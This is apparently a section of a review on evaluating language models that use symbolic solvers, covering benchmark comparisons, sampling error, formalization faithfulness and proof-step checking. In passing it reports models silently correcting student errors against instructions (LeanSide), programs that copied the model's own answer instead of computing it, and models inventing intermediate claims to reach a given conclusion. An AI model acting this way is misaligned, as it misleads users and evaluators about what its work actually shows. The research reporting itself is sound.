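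The comparison is uneven in other ways. Logic-LM was scored without its repair loop, while SymbolLKG could retry up to three times. Judging from how many more programs ran after repair, the loop would have added only about one point to GPT-4's score on AR-LSAT and almost nothing on FOLIO. The two systems also may not have been tested on the same problems. Pan and colleagues used all 204 problems in FOLIO's test set. SymbolLKG's score of 71.39% would mean 145.6 right answers out of 204, so it must come from a different selection of problems or from an average. Fan and colleagues do not state how many problems they used.

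The SymbolLKG paper attributes its AR-LSAT result partly to the router, which chose Z3. Logic-LM also used Z3 for every AR-LSAT problem, so the choice of solver cannot explain SymbolLKG's lead of almost 15 points. The lead on ProntoQA mostly reflects a poor score for Logic-LM, since GPT-4 reached 98.79% there without any solver. On the other four datasets, SymbolLKG averages 73.4% and Logic-LM 72.3%.

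Fan and colleagues offer a plausible but untested explanation for the two losses. Logic-LM's prompts are specific to each dataset, whereas SymbolLKG's general scheme often labels complicated premises "generic", which gives the router little information.

Measuring what each component contributes requires removing it while keeping everything else the same. Fan and colleagues report no run that gives Llama the whole text instead of a selected part of the graph, and none that assigns a fixed solver to each dataset. Their router test measures agreement with a list of expected solvers, and their recall scores count passages. No experiment in the paper measures whether the reasoning paths are correct, meaning that the premises are complete, the formulas are faithful, and the answer comes from the derivation.

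#### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of possible problems, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. For a system that scores 75% on 200 problems, the usual 95% margin of error is:

```
1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.060
```

The margin of error is six points either way, so a score of 75% is compatible with a true accuracy from 69% to 81%. When two such systems are tested on separate samples, the margin of error for the difference between their scores is about 8.5 points.

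If SymbolLKG's tests were as large as Logic-LM's, its deficit on FOLIO and small lead on LogicalDeduction could be due to chance, but its lead on AR-LSAT could not, because the margin there is about nine points. These margins don't account for variation between runs of the same system, and Fan and colleagues report no repeated runs. In Lee's experiment with language models, about one result in 19 switched between right and wrong when the same test was run twice.

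#### The multi-hop scores

SymbolLKG has a clearer lead on questions that draw on several passages. HippoRAG 2, which also retrieves passages through a graph, is the best competitor on all three datasets. Exact match is the share of answers identical to the expected one, and F1 gives partial credit for shared words.

| Score (%) | HippoRAG 2, exact match | SymbolLKG, exact match | HippoRAG 2, F1 | SymbolLKG, F1 |
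|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 65.0 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 74.9 |
| HotpotQA | 62.7 | 73.8 | 75.5 | 81.5 |
| MuSiQue | 37.2 | 48.6 | 48.6 | 59.4 |

A language model writes these answers, so the gains are not evidence about solvers. It is also unclear how much of the gains comes from the graph. On HotpotQA, the first five items SymbolLKG retrieved contained 84.1% of the supporting evidence, compared with 83.0% for an older method that combines HippoRAG with repeated searches. The older method gave the exact answer to 45.7% of the questions, 28 percentage points below SymbolLKG, and better retrieval can hardly explain a gap that large.

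One possible reason is that SymbolLKG's answering model reads the original passages as well as the selected part of the graph. Fan and colleagues do not say whether the competing systems also received all the passages for each question. A run with the same model and passages but no graph would show what the graph adds.

### When accuracy is good evidence

Even so, accuracy can reveal a lot about the formulas. A low score puts a firm limit on f. SymbolLKG's 57.85% on AR-LSAT means that on at least 42% of the problems something went wrong between the text and the answer, unless the labels are at fault. For a high score to be informative, there must be some reason to think that g is small. Rearranging the formula gives:

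```
f = (accuracy − g) / (1 − g)
```

AR-LSAT questions have five options, so if SymbolLKG's unfaithful formalizations did no better than random guessing, g would be 20% and f would be 47.3%. If they did as well as GPT-4 did on the problems where Logic-LM's code failed, g would be 34.8% and f would be only 35.4%.

On some other problems, a random guess is almost never right. A logic-grid puzzle with five houses and four features, such as colour and pet, has 120⁴, or about 207 million, possible solutions, because each feature can be arranged in 120 ways. A program with badly wrong constraints will therefore rarely print the right one.

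*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* gives strong evidence that solvers improve accuracy on hard puzzles. GPT-4o solved 8.9% of them when it reasoned in words, 26.5% when it wrote Python programs for a constraint solver, and 62.1% when it was also shown one example of such a program. It solved so few puzzles in words that it cannot have worked out most of these answers itself and copied them into the programs. CodeLlama-13B, a much weaker model, solved 20.0% of the hard puzzles with a solver, more than twice GPT-4o's score without one.

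Most of the programs that solved hard puzzles must therefore have contained nearly all the constraints that mattered. They didn't have to be entirely faithful, because a puzzle can include redundant clues. In the office problem, the solver would still give the right answer without the condition C2 = P1.

In the same study, using a solver lowered accuracy on EntailmentBank, where a model has to combine known facts in several steps to reach a conclusion. GPT-4o scored 81.8% when it reasoned in words and 27.4% when it wrote Prolog programs. Many of the necessary rules are implicit in the meanings of words, so the programs left them out. GPT-4o wrote the programs without being shown an example, which probably lowered the Prolog score further.

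### Solver systems and reasoning models working alone

The argument from hard puzzles works only if the language model cannot solve them itself, and models newer than GPT-4o reason at length before they answer. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) compares answering directly with writing a program, either in plain Python or for Z3. It tests six models, including four reasoning models (GPT-5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B). Each model attempted 100 problems of each of four kinds: scheduling a meeting, planning a trip, planning a day of meetings across a city, and solving a logic grid. If a program crashed or found no solution, the model had up to five chances to revise it.

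Answering directly was more accurate than using programs in 12 of the 16 combinations of reasoning model and problem type, and in 4 of 8 for the two other models. The programs did worst on trip planning. They did better than direct answers when DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 planned a day of meetings, so the result depends on the task as well as the model.

Accuracy also fell steeply on larger problems when the models wrote programs. In 10 of 12 combinations, Python programs solved less than half as many problems in the fifth with the most constraints as in the fifth with the fewest. Programs were expected to have the advantage on large problems because the number of possible solutions grows exponentially with the size of a problem, while the number of constraints to translate grows much more slowly. But even a small error rate per constraint could cause the drop in accuracy. If a model translates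 each constraint correctly 97% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all of them right in 74% of problems with 10 constraints but only 40% of problems with 30.

Amonkar and colleagues manually examined 80 programs written by GPT-5 and Qwen3, and the errors they found fit this explanation. Most of the errors in meaning were constraints that the model had written incorrectly, such as a meeting time of 9:16 instead of 9:18. Missing constraints and misuse of the solver were less common. A program with a wrong time still runs, so a repair loop would miss the error.

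Amonkar and colleagues later studied models that solve problems in their written reasoning and found that this reasoning was usually right. Among the complete answers they could check, 2% were wrong for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 11% for Qwen3.8-27B and 13% for GPT-OSS-120B. Programs that computed the answer from scratch printed the same answer as the reasoning in 88% of cases. High accuracy in such a system is weak evidence that the solver was needed, because the model could have produced most of the answers without it.

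*Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) reports a similar pattern in proving properties of computer programs. Its system includes a rule-based stage that proposes facts for the proof without using a language model. Adding this stage led to a net gain of 36 solved problems with Llama-3.1-8B, 22 with Qwen2.5-7B and 15 with GPT-OSS-20B. There was no net gain with GPT-OSS-120B, because that model found the same facts by itself. A gain measured with one language model may therefore disappear with a stronger one.

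Results from other studies are mixed. Xu and colleagues found large gains from solvers with GPT-4o on every dataset except FOLIO. The recent models that Canoğlu and Qara tested also did slightly better on FOLIO without a solver. In Wang and colleagues' study of contracts, all five models scored higher when they judged the formulas themselves than when Z3 did. Solvers generally raise accuracy most when the search is too large for the language model and the rules are explicit in the text. Few of these comparisons include the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably need a solver for fewer problems.

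A language model with a symbolic solver may be worth using even if it is no more accurate than the model alone, because users can inspect the formulas and check the derivation. Benchmark accuracy doesn't measure that benefit.

### Evaluations that look past the answer

The simplest improvement is to report results separately for the problems on which the solver ran. Pan and colleagues did this, and their figures give a much tighter limit on f than accuracy does. On AR-LSAT, the solver ran and gave the right answer for 19.6% of the problems before any repair. If the labels are right, GPT-4 cannot have written faithful, working formulas for more than 19.6% of the problems, although Logic-LM's accuracy was 43.0%. On FOLIO, the limit is 64.2%, compared with an accuracy of 78.9%. Fan and colleagues do not report how often SymbolLKG's code ran, so readers cannot calculate such limits for it.

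Amonkar and colleagues further divide the outcomes into crashes, programs that find no plan, wrong plans and correct plans. A system can detect the first two by itself and then retry or warn the user. In their tests, revision removed most of the crashes and missing plans, but it could not reduce the number of existing wrong plans, which users cannot tell apart from correct ones by looking at them.

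Hiding a problem's values until the program runs can also show how much accuracy depended on copied answers. In the later study by Amonkar and colleagues, hiding the values barely changed average accuracy, but it raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 66% to 82% when the model wrote Python to plan a day of meetings. In that setting, the model solved 28 problems only when the values were hidden, and for 13 of them its original program had relied on the model's own answer.

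#### Questions that separate right from wrong formulas

Benchmark designers can also reduce g through the questions they choose. In the invented example at the start of this section, 70% of the formalizations are faithful and accuracy is 85%. Suppose that every problem has two questions, like those about Ana and Ben, and that each unfaithful formalization gets exactly one of them right. Accuracy per question is still 85%, but if a problem counts as solved only when both answers are right, the score falls to 70%, which equals f. Randomly chosen questions would lower the score less, to 77.5% if an unfaithful formalization had an independent 50% chance of getting each one right.

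*Quizzing the Translation* (2026) presents a systematic way to write such questions. From a correct reference formula, the method derives statements that a faithful translation must entail and others that it must not. For "Every car has a black, round wheel", a translation must entail that every car has a round wheel, and it must not entail that *everything* has a black, round wheel. For the voting rule, the two kinds of probe could be:

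```
Must entail:      ∀x (Member(x) ∧ Paid(x) → MayVote(x))
Must not entail:  ∀x (Member(x) → MayVote(x))
```

The reversed rule, "whoever may vote is a member who has paid", fails the first probe, and the rule without the payment condition fails the second. Each probe is labeled with the feature it tests, so a failure also indicates what went wrong. Like other comparisons with a reference formula, the method depends on matching predicate names. When it cannot match them, it flags the translation instead of scoring it.

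Luck also matters less when a question has more possible answers. In one task in *LogicSkills* (2026), the model reads a set of premises and six possible conclusions, and must list exactly those that follow. Random guessing succeeds once in 64 attempts, compared with once in two for a true-or-false question. The benchmark separately scores the skills of translating a sentence into a formula and constructing a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion false. Z3 checks all three skills, and for the last two it accepts any correct response.

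A test that uses only correct reasoning steps can also miss a system's errors. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates each step of a student's proof into Lean and checks it. Experts found that the system had handled 18 of 1,038 correct steps unfaithfully (about 2%), but 22 of 117 incorrect steps (about 19%). In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose so that the sizes of two matrices no longer matched, and the model silently corrected it despite instructions to keep such mistakes.

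Any direct measure of faithfulness also depends on how strictly faithfulness is defined. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, a judge model is instructed to count a formula as correct if it is the best possible approximation with the symbols provided. Under this definition, "all members may vote" could pass as a translation of "all members who have paid may vote" if the vocabulary had no symbol for payment.

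#### Checking every step

The proofs themselves can also be scored. For *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 900 problems in which the conclusion always follows from the premises, usually by several routes. They built each problem backwards from its conclusion, adding premises using seven basic forms of argument, such as "if p then q; p; therefore q". They used a language model to turn the formulas into a story, and Prover9 to discard any problem with an invalid step or contradictory premises.

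Each problem comes with a complete list of its minimal sets of premises. A set is minimal if the conclusion follows from it but no longer follows when any one premise is removed. In the voting example, the only minimal set for "Ana may vote" is the rule, her membership and her payment. If the text added that committee members may vote and that Ana is on the committee, those two premises would form a second minimal set. Each problem in LogicGraph has between 2 and 19 minimal sets.

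The models had to write as many separate proofs as they could. A language model then translated every step into a formula, and Prover9 checked whether each step followed from the premises cited for it and whether the conclusion followed from the original premises used in the proof. This procedure agreed with human experts on 98.8% of steps and 95.2% of whole proofs. Language models that judged the proofs directly, with the correct proofs for reference, agreed with the experts on only 71% to 84% of whole proofs.

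The next table gives results for some of the models, several of which have since been superseded. The columns show the share of problems for which the model wrote at least one valid proof, the share of its proofs that were valid, and the share of possible proofs that it found.

| Results (%) | Problems with a valid proof | Valid proofs | Possible proofs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.1 | 90.1 | 59.6 |
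| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 91.2 | 76.9 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 88.0 | 77.0 | 39.8 |
| Kimi K2, thinking | 72.2 | 48.2 | 29.0 |
| o3 | 58.3 | 50.8 | 17.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 36.1 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.6 | 9.7 | 6.0 |

The conclusion is always true given the premises, so scoring it alone would not reveal which proofs are invalid. About one in ten of Gemini 3 Pro's proofs and about half of Kimi K2's were invalid. Most errors were in the logic rather than in reading the text. Typically, a step did not follow from the premises cited for it or needed premises that the model had not cited. Wu and colleagues suggest that models work backwards from the required result and invent intermediate claims when they cannot find a real connection.

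The design probably exaggerates how often such proofs fail in ordinary use. A model that keeps generating proofs after it has run out of valid ones is likely to produce bad ones. The checker also relies on a language model for translation, so it can reject a valid step by mistranslating it. It disagreed with the experts on about 5% of proofs, which is half the failure rate measured for Gemini 3 Pro. These stories are also easier to translate than most documents, because they were generated from formulas.

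A valid proof in this test does not show how the model reached its conclusion, because the problem supplied the conclusion in advance. The lists of minimal sets would help a tester investigate this by deleting premises, because they show which deletions should change the answer. For example, if Ana may vote both as a paid-up member and as a committee member, deleting only the premise that she paid should not change the answer.
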